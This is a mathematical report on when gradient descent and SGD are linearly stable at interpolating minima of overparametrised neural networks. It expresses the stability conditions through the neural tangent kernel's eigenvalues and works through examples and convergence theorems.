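# Linear stability of gradient descent and SGD at interpolating minima, and its expression through the neural tangent kernel

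## Interpolating minima, the two algorithms and the tangent kernel

In neural network training, a solution is linearly stable if a training algorithm, with each update replaced by its linear approximation at the solution, stays close to the solution when it starts very close to it. The notion became important because modern networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so they can fit the examples exactly in infinitely many ways, and these fits can behave quite differently on new inputs. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) studied which of these fits stochastic gradient descent can reach for a given step size and batch size. The answer depends on the curvature of the loss at the solution, which can be computed from the neural tangent kernel matrix, a matrix with one row and one column per training example.

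### The loss and the two algorithms

Let f(θ, x) be the output of a network, a single number, for an input x and a vector θ of D parameters. The training data are N inputs x₁, …, x_N with targets y₁, …, y_N. The residual on example i is rᵢ(θ) = f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ, and the squared loss is

L(θ) = (1/2N) Σᵢ rᵢ(θ)²,

which is the average of the per-example losses Lᵢ = ½rᵢ². The problem is overparametrised when D > N. When D < N there are more equations f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ than unknowns, and generically no θ satisfies them all. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat the two regimes separately for this reason: with D < N one worries whether training reaches the (usually unique) global minimum, and with D > N one also has to ask which global minimum it reaches.

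Gradient descent (GD) repeats the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where η > 0 is the step size, or learning rate. After the random choice of a starting point nothing else in GD is random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full loss at each step by the average loss over a random batch of B examples:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) Σ ∇Lᵢ(θₜ), with the sum over the examples i in the batch.

Exact results depend on how batches are sampled. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, draw each batch uniformly from all subsets of size B, independently at each step, so an example cannot repeat within a batch but can appear in consecutive batches. Under this rule, SGD is the same as GD when B = N, and for every B the SGD step averaged over the random batch equals the GD step. Training code more often shuffles the data and goes through it once per epoch, which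 makes successive batches dependent.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output f(θ, xᵢ) with respect to θ. By the chain rule, ∇Lᵢ = rᵢgᵢ. At an interpolating minimum, every residual is zero, so every ∇Lᵢ is zero and neither gradient descent nor SGD moves, whichever batch SGD draws. At a minimum with some error left over, only the average of the ∇Lᵢ is zero, so SGD keeps moving around the minimum.

### Why the exact solutions form a surface

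Let M be the set of all interpolating minima, that is, all θ with f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. These are N equations in D unknowns, so we expect M to have dimension D − N. By the regular value theorem, M is a smooth manifold of this dimension if the output gradients g₁, …, g_N are linearly independent at every point of M. Near any of its points, N suitably chosen coordinates are then smooth functions of the other D − N. For a network with a million parameters and ten thousand training examples, M would have 990,000 dimensions.

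One can test linear independence with the N by N kernel matrix G, whose entries are the inner products

Gᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ.

This is the neural tangent kernel of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, evaluated on the training inputs. The entry Gᵢⱼ measures how much a small gradient step on example j changes the output on example i. In general G depends on θ, although in very wide networks, under a suitable scaling, it hardly moves during training. For any vector c of N coefficients,

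cᵀGc = ‖c₁g₁ + … + c_N g_N‖².

The right-hand side is never negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues. The right-hand side is zero for some nonzero c exactly when the gradients are linearly dependent, so the gradients are linearly independent if and only if the smallest eigenvalue λmin is positive. MacDonald and Vidal (2026) note this equivalence in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*. Some authors define overparametrisation by the condition that the kernel has full rank instead of by counting parameters.

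Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that the condition holds for generic targets when the network is smooth and D > N. The result appeared in a journal as *Global Minima of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021). Let F(θ) be the vector of the N outputs, so that M is the set where F(θ) equals the target vector y. By Sard's theorem, the target vectors for which some exact solution has dependent gradients form a set of zero volume in N-dimensional space. If the given targets lie in that set, an arbitrarily small change takes them out of it.

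Cooper's theorem allows M to be empty, which matters when two training inputs coincide and have the same target. Their output gradients are then identical, so λmin = 0 everywhere, and a tiny change to one of the two targets satisfies the theorem only because it leaves no exact solution. Cooper assumes distinct inputs, and for those proves separately that solutions exist when the last hidden layer has at least N units and the activation function is zero for negative arguments and increasing for positive ones. The proof projects the inputs onto a line where they stay distinct and sets one threshold just below each projected point. The matrix of hidden activations is then triangular with a nonzero diagonal, so one can solve for the output weights. This width is sufficient but probably far from necessary. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) reports the expectation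 that M is non-empty at much smaller widths. The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU activation, which has a corner at zero, but allows versions with the corner rounded off.

The surface M is usually curved. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, and a curved surface is not convex, so the loss cannot be convex in any neighbourhood of a point where M curves. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) states this as a proposition, under a condition on the rank of the second derivatives of the outputs. Standard convergence theory for convex functions is therefore of limited help, even very close to a solution.

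### The curvature at an interpolating minimum

The curvature of the loss is its Hessian, the D by D matrix of second derivatives. Two differentiations give it. The gradient is

∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ.

In each term both factors depend on θ. The derivative of rᵢ is gᵢ, and the derivative of gᵢ is the second-derivative matrix ∇²fᵢ of the output on example i. The product rule gives

∇²L = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ.

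The first sum, the Gauss–Newton term, contains only first derivatives of the network and has no negative eigenvalues. The second sum weights the curvature of each output by its residual and vanishes on M, where every rᵢ is zero. So at an interpolating minimum the Hessian H is exactly the average of the outer products gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Let S be the D by N matrix with columns g₁, …, g_N. Then H = (1/N)SSᵀ, while G = SᵀS. The two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues apart from the factor 1/N. To see this, take an eigenvector v of G with eigenvalue λ > 0. Then

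H(Sv) = (1/N)S(SᵀSv) = (λ/N)Sv,

and Sv is not zero because ‖Sv‖² = vᵀGv = λ‖v‖². So λ/N is an eigenvalue of H. In the other direction, if Hw = μw with μ ≠ 0, then Sᵀw is a nonzero eigenvector of G with eigenvalue Nμ. The correspondence also preserves multiplicities. When λmin > 0, the Hessian therefore has N positive eigenvalues, which are those of G/N, and D − N zeros, in agreement with a count that Cooper obtained geometrically. The largest eigenvalue of H, the sharpness, is λmax/N.

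Away from M the identity is only approximate, and the error grows with the residuals. Cooper cites experiments in which the Hessians of trained networks had many zero eigenvalues, some positive ones and a few small negative ones. With the squared loss, the negative ones can come only from the residual term, so they appear only when training stopped short of an exact fit. In practice researchers often drop this term. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) finds the flat directions of the loss from the Gauss–Newton term alone. Multiplying that term by a vector takes one forward and one backward derivative pass, without forming the full matrix. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) studies the kernel matrix instead of the Hessian because the kernel is easier to analyse.

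### Tangent and normal directions

At each point of M, the parameter space splits into two orthogonal subspaces. The normal space is the span of g₁, …, g_N and has dimension N. A small move in any normal direction changes at least one output to first order. The tangent space consists of all vectors orthogonal to every gᵢ and has dimension D − N. M extends in the tangent directions, and a small move along any of them leaves every output unchanged to first order. H maps every tangent vector to zero.

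Now let δₜ be the displacement of θₜ from an interpolating minimum. Near the minimum, to first order, ∇Lᵢ ≈ gᵢ(gᵢ · δₜ), with gᵢ taken at the minimum. The linearised algorithms are

GD: δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)δₜ

SGD: δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − (η/B) Σ gᵢ(gᵢ · δₜ), with the sum over the batch.

Every correction is a combination of the gᵢ, so it lies in the normal directions, and its size depends only on the normal part of δₜ. The tangent part never changes. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove this for SGD, for every sequence of batches. Stability therefore concerns only the normal part. If it required the whole displacement to shrink, no point of M would be stable, because a displacement along M persists. Such a displacement is also harmless, since it leads to a neighbouring exact solution.

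This conclusion holds for the linearised update. The actual algorithms are nonlinear and can drift along M. MacDonald and Vidal show that near the flattest minima, GD with a large step oscillates across M while moving slowly along it towards lower sharpness.

The normal part has a convenient description in terms of the fit. To first order the residuals are r = Sᵀδ, and multiplying the GD recursion by Sᵀ gives

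rₜ₊₁ = (I − (η/N)G)rₜ.

An SGD step on a single example i changes the residual on every example j by −ηGⱼᵢrᵢ. The evolution of the residuals therefore depends only on G, η and the choice of examples, not directly on the D parameters. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, use an equivalent change of coordinates to show that the stability of a minimum under GD or SGD depends on the network only through G.

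Stability matters because it limits where training can end. Every point of M is a fixed point of both algorithms, so a run that started exactly on M would stay there even if the point were unstable. But runs start outside M and normally do not reach it in finitely many steps, so they must take infinitely many steps near any point to which they converge. If the updates there enlarge the normal displacement, the iterates move away before they can settle. Chemnitz and Engel proved this for the full nonlinear algorithms. Under random initialisation, and if the update maps do not send regions of positive volume to sets of zero volume, the algorithms have zero probability of converging to any point of M in a small enough neighbourhood of a linearly unstable minimum. They have positive probability of converging to a point of M in any given neighbourhood of a linearly stable minimum. The theorem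 covers GD at every point of M and single-example SGD at points that meet two mild non-degeneracy conditions on the gᵢ.

### Two worked examples

**Example (a): the hyperbola.** Take the model f = uv with two parameters u and v, and one training example with target 1. Here D = 2, N = 1 and L = ½(uv − 1)². The exact solutions form the hyperbola uv = 1, a curve of dimension D − N = 1 with two branches. The output gradient is g = (v, u), so G is the single number u² + v². G is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 16.06 at (4, ¼), and it grows without limit in both directions along each branch. The model computes the same function at all these points, but the sharpness can differ between them by an arbitrarily large factor. At each point, (v, u) is normal to the curve and (u, −v) is tangent to it.

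Off the hyperbola, the residual term also contributes to the Hessian, which has diagonal entries v² and u² and off-diagonal entries 2uv − 1. Its determinant is (1 − uv)(3uv − 1), which is zero on M, as expected with one flat direction. The determinant is negative where uv is slightly above 1, so there are points arbitrarily close to M where the loss curves downwards in some direction, which is the failure of convexity described above.

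The example also shows why Cooper's theorem needs the word "generic". If the target is 0 instead of 1, the exact solutions are the two coordinate axes. They cross at the origin, where g = (0, 0) and G = 0, so the solution set is not a smooth curve there. Any other target, however close to 0, gives a hyperbola, which is smooth.

**Example (b): two correlated examples.** Take two samples whose kernel matrix at the minimum is

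G = [[4, 2], [2, 4]].

Both output gradients have length 2 and the angle between them is 60 degrees. The eigenvectors of G are (1, 1), with eigenvalue λmax = 6, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue λmin = 2. Dividing by N = 2 gives 3 and 1, so the sharpness is 3. The first eigenvector corresponds to errors of the same sign on both examples, and the second to errors of opposite sign.

The linear model f = θ · x, with three parameters and inputs (2, 0, 0) and (1, √3, 0), has this kernel. Its gradients are the inputs themselves, so G is the same at every θ, and M is a straight line parallel to the third axis. The Hessian restricted to the first two coordinates is [[2.5, √3/2], [√3/2, 1.5]]. Its trace is 4 and its determinant is 3, so its eigenvalues are again 3 and 1. The Hessian of either example alone, gᵢgᵢᵀ, has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 4. The largest curvature in an SGD step on one example is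 therefore 4, compared with 3 for GD on the averaged loss, and this is why the two algorithms have different step-size limits.

### Converting between conventions

Papers normalise the loss differently, so a formula copied from one paper into the setting of another can be wrong by a factor of N or 2N. The table compares the usual forms of the squared loss with the one used here. The last column gives the η to use in this report's formulas when another paper uses GD with step size s.

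| Loss | Nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian on M | Equivalent η |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2N) Σ rᵢ² | those of G/N | s |
| ½ Σ rᵢ² | those of G | Ns |
| Σ rᵢ² | those of 2G | 2Ns |

Chemnitz and Engel average the loss, as in the first row. MacDonald and Vidal sum it, as in the second row. The 2020 work on loss landscapes and the 2026 work on null spaces also use the sum. Cooper uses the convention in the third row. Dropping the ½ from an averaged loss doubles the Hessian. For example, Chemnitz and colleagues illustrate their theory on the hyperbola of example (a) with the loss (1 − uv)², so the curvatures in their picture are twice those given above.

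Jacot and colleagues define the kernel without a factor 1/N and put the averaging in the loss, and G follows their convention. In the work on Hessian spectra and data, the kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the averaged Gauss–Newton matrix, so it includes the factor 1/N, and its eigenvalues must be multiplied by N to obtain λmax and λmin. For a network with q outputs, each output on each example counts as a separate row, so G is a qN by qN matrix and M has dimension D − qN. Cooper writes n for the number of parameters and d for the number of samples, while Mulayoff and Michaeli swap the two letters and write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss, not of the output. In the null-space paper, G denotes the D by D Gauss–Newton matrix.

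The product of the step size and a Hessian eigenvalue is a safe check because it is the same in every convention. Rescaling the loss multiplies the eigenvalue by some factor, and the step size must be divided by that factor to produce the same run. In example (b), the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 3, 6 or 12 in the three rows of the table, the corresponding step sizes are η, η/2 and η/4, and the product is always 3η.

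## When gradient descent is stable: the largest and smallest kernel eigenvalues

### One step, mode by mode

Close to an interpolating minimum, one GD step turns the residual vector r into (I − (η/N)G)r, up to an error of second order. G is symmetric, so it has N orthogonal eigenvectors, and any residual vector is a sum of them with suitable coefficients. A GD step keeps the eigenvectors and multiplies the coefficient of the k-th one, whose eigenvalue is λₖ, by

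1 − ηλₖ/N.

If ηλₖ/N is between 0 and 1, this component of the error (a normal mode) shrinks at each step and keeps its sign. At exactly 1, it disappears in one step. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots, so the error changes sign but still shrinks. Above 2, the error changes sign and grows.

In the long run the mode whose factor is furthest from zero dominates. As a function of λ, |1 − ηλ/N| has the shape of a V, so its largest value over the eigenvalues occurs at one end of their range, at λmax or at λmin. Chemnitz and Engel measure stability by the logarithm of this value,

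μ = log max(|1 − ηλmax/N|, |1 − ηλmin/N|).

After t steps, the distance to M has changed by a factor of roughly exp(μt). The loss is quadratic in that distance, so it has changed by a factor of roughly exp(2μt). The minimum is linearly stable if μ < 0 and linearly unstable if μ > 0.

Because λmin > 0, every factor is below 1. A mode can fail to shrink only if its factor is −1 or lower, and as η grows the mode of λmax gets there first. So μ < 0 exactly when

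η < 2N/λmax,

which is the same as a sharpness below 2/η. The smallest eigenvalue has no influence on whether the minimum is stable.

It does influence the speed. For small η the slowest mode is the one with eigenvalue λmin, and a larger step helps it. At some point the overshoot of the λmax mode, ηλmax/N − 1, becomes the larger of the two factors, and from there a larger step slows convergence down. The two are equal at

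η = 2N/(λmax + λmin),

where both have size (λmax − λmin)/(λmax + λmin). This is the best step size for the linearised algorithm. If λmax is 1,000 times λmin, the best factor is about 0.998, and GD needs about 3,450 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold. The best step size is then 99.9% of the stability limit, so on a badly conditioned kernel the fastest step is almost an unstable one.

When Chemnitz and Engel discuss tracking μ during training, they write it as log|1 − η × sharpness|, which uses only the largest eigenvalue. This formula always has the correct sign, but it overstates the speed of convergence for every η below the best step size. In their introduction they use the logarithm of the norm of I − ηH over the whole parameter space, which can never be negative when D > N because the tangent directions contribute a factor of 1. The general form is the one they derive from the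 kernel, log‖I − (η/N)G‖, which agrees with the definition of μ above. When λmin is tiny, μ is about −ηλmin/N for most step sizes, so it is just below zero even far from the stability limit. A measured μ near zero is therefore no evidence that the sharpness is near 2/η, and for GD, plotting the sharpness itself is more informative.

### The two examples at several step sizes

In example (b), N = 2, λmax = 6 and λmin = 2, so the limit is 2N/λmax = 2/3 and the best step size is 4/8 = 1/2. Because the model is linear, the linearised update is exact and the following numbers hold at any distance from M.

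| η | Factor for errors (1, 1) | Factor for errors (1, −1) | μ | Steps to reduce the error 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.105 | 66 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 10 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.223 | 31 |
| 0.7 | −1.1 | 0.3 | 0.095 | the error grows |

The smallest eigenvalue sets the rate at η = 0.1, and the largest sets it at η = 0.6. At η = 0.1, using only the largest eigenvalue would give a factor of 0.7 instead of 0.9, and 20 steps instead of 66.

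Gradient descent can reduce the error at first even when it is unstable. Suppose that η = 0.7, the second example is already fitted, and the first has residual 1. The sum of squared residuals starts at 1 and is 0.65, 0.74, 0.89 and 1.07 after the next four steps. It falls at first because the (1, −1) component of the error shrinks quickly, then rises as the growth of the (1, 1) component dominates.

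Example (a) has one training example, so the only factor is 1 − η(u² + v²), and a point on the hyperbola uv = 1 is stable when u² + v² < 2/η. At η = 0.8 the bound is 2.5. Substituting v = 1/u gives u⁴ − 2.5u² + 1 < 0, so u² lies between 0.5 and 2. The stable minima on the positive branch have u between 0.707 and 1.414, and those on the negative branch are their mirror images. A larger step size shortens both intervals. Since u² + v² is at least 2 on the hyperbola, with equality only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), no minimum is stable when η > 1.

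GD can approach a sharper minimum faster than the flattest one. At η = 0.4 the factor is zero where u² + v² = 2.5, for example at (1.414, 0.707), while at the flattest minimum, (1, 1), it is 0.2.

### Leaving an unstable minimum

Linear instability only describes what happens next to the minimum. For this model we also know what happens later, thanks to a theorem of Liang and Montúfar that Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, restates. Let

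Q(u, v) = u² + v² + √((u² + v²)² − 16(uv − 1)).

For η < 1, GD converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point with Q < 8/η, and diverges from almost every starting point with Q > 8/η. On the hyperbola, the second term under the root is zero, so Q = 2(u² + v²) and the minima fall into three groups. Minima with u² + v² < 2/η are stable. If u² + v² is between 2/η and 4/η, GD moves away from the minimum but converges to another exact solution. If u² + v² > 4/η, GD diverges from almost every starting point near the minimum.

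Chemnitz and colleagues plot a run from the middle group, with η = 0.5 and the starting point (2.5, 0.41). The numbers here are for the loss ½(uv − 1)², because their loss, which omits the ½, would leave no stable stretch of minima at this step size. The nearest minima have u² + v² ≈ 6.4, above the limit of 4, and the linear factor is about −2.2. The first five residuals are 0.025, −0.055, 0.121, −0.267 and 0.577, each about −2.2 times the one before. After that the linear approximation fails. The run crosses the hyperbola, passes close to the origin and, within twenty steps, is very close to (−1, −1), one of the two flattest minima.

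When η > 1, there is no stable minimum, but GD does not necessarily diverge. Moon proved that for η between 1 and √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236, almost every starting point in an explicit region leads to an oscillation between two points on the line u = v. At η = 1.05, the product uv alternates between 0.762 and 1.190, so the loss stays bounded but never reaches zero.

In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) run GD with η = 2/39 on the quadratic 20x² + y², whose sharpness is 40. GD diverges because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. Applying tanh to this quadratic hardly changes the landscape near the minimum but flattens it further out, and GD with the same step size stays bounded. They then fit the data point (1, 0) with a single hidden neuron, starting from weights (13, 0.01) with η = 2/150. GD diverges quickly without an activation function,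 but with a tanh activation it moves along the valley of minima and converges to one with sharpness approximately 2/η.

### The 2018 measurements

Wu and colleagues tested the bound on neural networks seven years before the theorem below appeared in print. They trained a fully connected network with 898,510 parameters on 1,000 images from FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and a VGG-type convolutional network with 71,410 parameters on 1,000 images of airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR10. They ran GD on the mean squared error until the training loss was below 10⁻⁴. They ran each setting from five independent random starts and recorded the sharpness at the end of each run.

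| η | Bound 2/η | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 ± 4.3 | 198.9 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 ± 0.5 | 39.8 ± 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 ± 0.15 | 19.8 ± 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 ± 0.0 | 3.6 ± 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 ± 0.0 | GD blew up |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.0 | GD blew up |

No average sharpness exceeds the bound, and in nine of the ten settings that converged, the average is at least 90% of the bound. Stability does not explain why the averages are so close to it, because the condition allows any flatter minimum, and the runs with larger steps show that flatter ones exist. Wu and colleagues suggested that GD tends to end at the sharpest minimum where it is stable because sharp minima are much more numerous than flat ones. They did not expect this for very small steps, because very sharp minima are also rare, and the FashionMNIST result at η = 0.01 fits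 that view. Later work traced how the sharpness often rises to 2/η during training.

They also tested instability more directly by changing the step size in the middle of a run. GD with η = 0.1 reached a solution with sharpness 19.7 on FashionMNIST, and one with sharpness 19.9 on a version of the data with 200 extra randomly labelled images. Both values are just below the bound of 20. For η = 0.3 and η = 0.5 the bounds are 6.7 and 4, so both solutions should be unstable, and GD did leave both. This is good evidence that minima with sharpness above the bound are unstable in real networks, although the networks and data sets were small.

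### The theorem for the full algorithm

We can now state Chemnitz and Engel's theorem on the full nonlinear algorithm in terms of μ. The GD version, their Theorem A, concerns a smooth model and one fixed step size, and has three hypotheses.

The output gradients g₁, …, g_N must be linearly independent at every point of M, so that λmin > 0 there.

The distribution of the starting point must give positive probability to exactly those sets that have positive volume. A normal distribution with independent coordinates meets this condition, but starting with all weights at zero violates it, as does the fairly common practice of drawing the weights at random and setting the biases to zero.

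The GD map θ ↦ θ − η∇L(θ) must be non-singular, meaning that if a set has zero volume, the set of points that GD sends into it in one step also has zero volume. For most step sizes, some points land exactly on M. In example (a) with η = 0.8, the point u = v ≈ 0.7247 lands on (1, 1) in one step. Non-singularity ensures that the set of such points has zero volume, so a random start hits one with probability zero.

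The conclusion is about the limit of the run. Since the start is random, the limit θ_lim is a random point of M, with an extra value "no limit" for runs that do not converge to M. One cannot ask which points GD reaches with positive probability, because M has uncountably many points and a typical one has probability zero even if GD always ends close to it. Chemnitz and Engel use the support of θ_lim instead. A point θ* of M belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of θ* in M, however small, contains θ_lim with positive probability. Theorem A then has two parts:

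- if μ(θ*) < 0, then θ* is in the support;
- if μ(θ*) > 0, then θ* is not in the support, so some neighbourhood of θ* in M contains θ_lim with probability zero.

In example (a) with η = 0.8, the support consists of the two arcs where |u| lies between 0.707 and 1.414. The theorem restricts the possible limits but does not predict which are likely, because it gives no lower bound on the positive probabilities. A stable minimum is in the support even if only one start in a billion leads there, and GD may fail to converge from most starting points.

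### Why stable points attract

For an isolated minimum, the first part would be a textbook result. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the update map, has absolute value below 1, the map contracts near the fixed point and gradient descent converges to it from every nearby starting point. This condition always fails on M because the Jacobian I − ηH leaves each of the D − N tangent directions unchanged and therefore has the eigenvalue 1 at least D − N times.

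An eigenvalue of 1 does not by itself determine whether a fixed point is stable. The map x ↦ x + x² has derivative 1 at its fixed point 0, and its iterates grow without bound from any positive start, however small. The linear part leaves every point where it is, so the x² term determines the behavior. For GD on M, one has to show that such terms cannot push the iterates along M indefinitely.

Chemnitz and Engel first choose local coordinates (v, w) in which M becomes flat. The D − N coordinates v run along M, the N coordinates w run across it, and M is the set w = 0. In these coordinates the linearised step is

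(v, w) ↦ (v, (I − (η/N)G)w).

Every point with w = 0 is a fixed point of the true GD map, so the linearised step is exact there. For any δ > 0, the error of the linearised step is therefore at most δ‖w‖ in a sufficiently small region around θ*. A general Taylor estimate would bound the error only by δ times the distance to θ*, which is not enough because it includes the distance along M.

With this estimate, each step shrinks the distance across M by a factor of at most γ = exp(μ) + δ. Since μ < 0, we can choose δ so small that γ < 1. After t steps the distance is at most γᵗ‖w₀‖. The movement along M in the next step is at most δγᵗ‖w₀‖, and the sum of all these movements is at most

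δ‖w₀‖/(1 − γ).

So the iterates stay in the small region, their v coordinates converge, and their w coordinates tend to zero. At the point (1, 1) of example (a) with η = 0.8, exp(μ) is 0.6. Taking δ = 0.1 gives γ = 0.7, so in these coordinates the total drift along M is at most a third of the initial distance from M.

For any neighbourhood U of θ* in M, this argument shows that GD converges to a point in U from every starting point in some nonempty open set of parameter space. Such a set has positive volume, so the random start falls in it with positive probability. The proof of this half of the theorem does not use non-singularity of the GD map.

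### Why unstable points repel almost every start

If μ > 0, at least one mode grows, but others may shrink, so GD can still converge to M from some starting points close to an unstable minimum. In example (b) with η = 0.7, errors of the form (c, −c) shrink to 0.3 times their size at every step. The parameters that produce such errors form a plane in the three-dimensional parameter space, and GD converges from every point on it. This is consistent with the theorem only because a plane has zero volume.

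The general proof divides the directions at θ* into two groups. The expanding directions have factors of absolute value above 1, and all others, including the tangent directions of M, are centre-stable. By the centre-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems, a small region around θ* contains a surface that is the graph of a function from the centre-stable coordinates to the expanding ones. Gradient descent started anywhere else in the region eventually leaves it. The surface has at most D − 1 dimensions, so its volume is zero. In example (b) it is the plane just described. At the point (2, ½) of example (a) with η = 0.8, the normal factor is −2.4 and the only other direction is tangent, so the surface is the hyperbola itself.

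Suppose a run converges to a point of M inside this region. From some step m onwards it stays in the region, so its position at step m is on the surface. The starting point lies on the surface with probability zero, and by non-singularity so does the position at every later step. There are countably many possible values of m, so the probability of converging to such a point is also zero.

The neutral directions are the reason for using a centre-stable surface, which contains these tangent directions and so covers all possible limits near θ* at once. Showing that the starting points leading to each separate limit have zero volume would not be enough, because there are uncountably many limits, and uncountably many sets of zero volume can fill a set of positive volume. This happens at stable points, where each limit on M may attract only a thin slice of starting points but the slices together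 fill an open region.

*Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers (2016)* had earlier applied the same idea to strict saddle points, which are critical points where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Its proof covers non-isolated saddles but requires a step size below 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature, so that the GD map is invertible. Ahn and colleagues used the argument for minima with sharpness above 2/η, assuming that the GD map is non-singular and that 1/η is not an eigenvalue of the Hessian at any stationary point. The eigenvalue condition makes the GD map locally invertible at those points. Chemnitz and Engel do not need it, because the centre-stable manifold theorem still holds, with small changes to the proof, when some factors are zero.

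### What remains open at μ = 0

Theorem A does not cover minima whose sharpness is exactly 2/η, and the examples show that such minima can be in the support or outside it. In example (a) with η = 0.8, the point (1.414, 0.707) has μ = 0 and is the end of a stretch of stable points, so it is in the support, which is closed by definition. Chemnitz and Engel expect this to be the typical case, but proving it would require more detailed knowledge of the network. In example (b), the sharpness is the same all along M, so at η = 2/3 every minimum has μ = 0. The (1, 1) part of the error changes sign at every step and never shrinks, so GD converges only from a plane of starting points and no minimum is in the support.

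If a minimum has μ = 0 and no stable minimum nearby, whether GD converges to it depends on higher derivatives of the loss. In example (a) with η = 1, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have μ = 0, and every other minimum is unstable. If GD starts near (1, 1) on the line u = v, with u = 1 + ε, one step maps ε to −ε − 3ε² − ε³, and two steps map it to approximately ε − 16ε³. GD therefore approaches the minimum, and after t steps each coordinate is about 1/(4√t) away. This distance is 0.0025 after 10,000 steps, whereas convergence to a stable minimum is normally exponential.

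Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, found the relevant combination of derivatives for losses of the form l(xy). At a minimum z of l, let

α = 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″,

with all derivatives taken at z. Gan calls the minimum product-stable if α > 0. For GD on l alone, with a step size slightly above 2/l″(z), almost all nearby starts then settle into an oscillation between two points on either side of z. For GD on l(xy), the oscillation has a further effect. While the product xy alternates between two values, x² + y² slowly decreases, and the sharpness of the nearby minima is proportional to x² + y². The run drifts along the valley in this way until the sharpness is below 2/η, and then it converges. For small η and suitable starts, Gan derived the final sharpness as

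2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α,

up to terms of higher order in η. So a run that starts next to a slightly unstable minimum ends at a slightly flatter one, just inside the stability limit.

For the squared loss l(z) = ½(z − 1)², the third and fourth derivatives are zero, so α = 0 and Gan's result does not apply to example (a). The oscillation in that example comes from the product structure. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) covers the more general case of two-layer linear networks, where the two-step oscillation appears continuously on the large-step side of the threshold at any width. This agrees with the orbit that Moon found just above η = 1.

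### When the gradients are dependent

If G has a zero eigenvalue at a minimum, the formula for μ contains a factor of 1, so μ cannot be negative. This is sometimes an artefact, as when the training set contains the same example twice. The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero then describes errors of opposite sign on the two copies, which never occur. Replacing λmin with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue gives the correct rate in this case.

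Gradients that become linearly dependent only at special points cause a real difficulty. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, mention the loss ½(y² − x²)², whose minima are the two lines y = x and y = −x. The Hessian is zero where the lines cross, so GD linearised there does not move from any starting point. GD itself, started on the y-axis near the origin, converges to the crossing point, but the distance decreases only like 1/(2√(ηt)). Cooper's theorem excludes crossings of this kind for generic targets.

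### When a step collapses a region

*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a one-dimensional loss for which the GD map can be singular. The loss is ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 for θ between −2 and 2, and θ² outside this interval. With η = 0.5, GD moves every point outside the interval to θ − 0.5 × 2θ = 0, which is a local maximum of the loss. GD then stays at a maximum with positive probability, so "almost never" conclusions fail. With η = 0.25, the step only halves θ outside the interval, so different starting points there stay different after the step.

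A collapse requires a region throughout which the Hessian has an eigenvalue equal to 1/η. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) proved that, for almost every step size, this does not happen in networks built from fully connected, convolutional or softmax attention layers, with any data and any analytic loss. The activation functions may be piecewise analytic, which includes ReLU. They first show that the loss is analytic outside a set of zero volume, so the determinant of I − ηH is also analytic there as a function of the parameters. On each connected piece of that domain, the determinant is therefore zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume, and it can be zero everywhere only for exceptional values of η. The result holds for any number of examples, so it also covers each single-batch step of SGD.

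This supplies the non-singularity hypothesis of Theorem A for almost every step size. It does not extend the whole theorem to ReLU networks, because Chemnitz and Engel assume a smooth model, as does Cooper's result on independent gradients.

In 2024, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar showed that the GD map is non-singular at every step size for linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function in between. With the squared loss, the determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in the weights, so it vanishes only on a set of zero volume unless it is zero everywhere. It is not zero everywhere, because the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues grow without limit as one moves out along the set of minima, and far enough out they all exceed 1/η.

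The 2024 paper also extends the claim, again at every step size, to any analytic loss with at least one non-constant Hessian eigenvalue, which is too strong. The loss ½x² + y⁴ has Hessian eigenvalues 12y² and 1, so GD with η = 1 sends the whole plane to the line x = 0 in one step. Restricting the claim to almost every step size avoids the problem.

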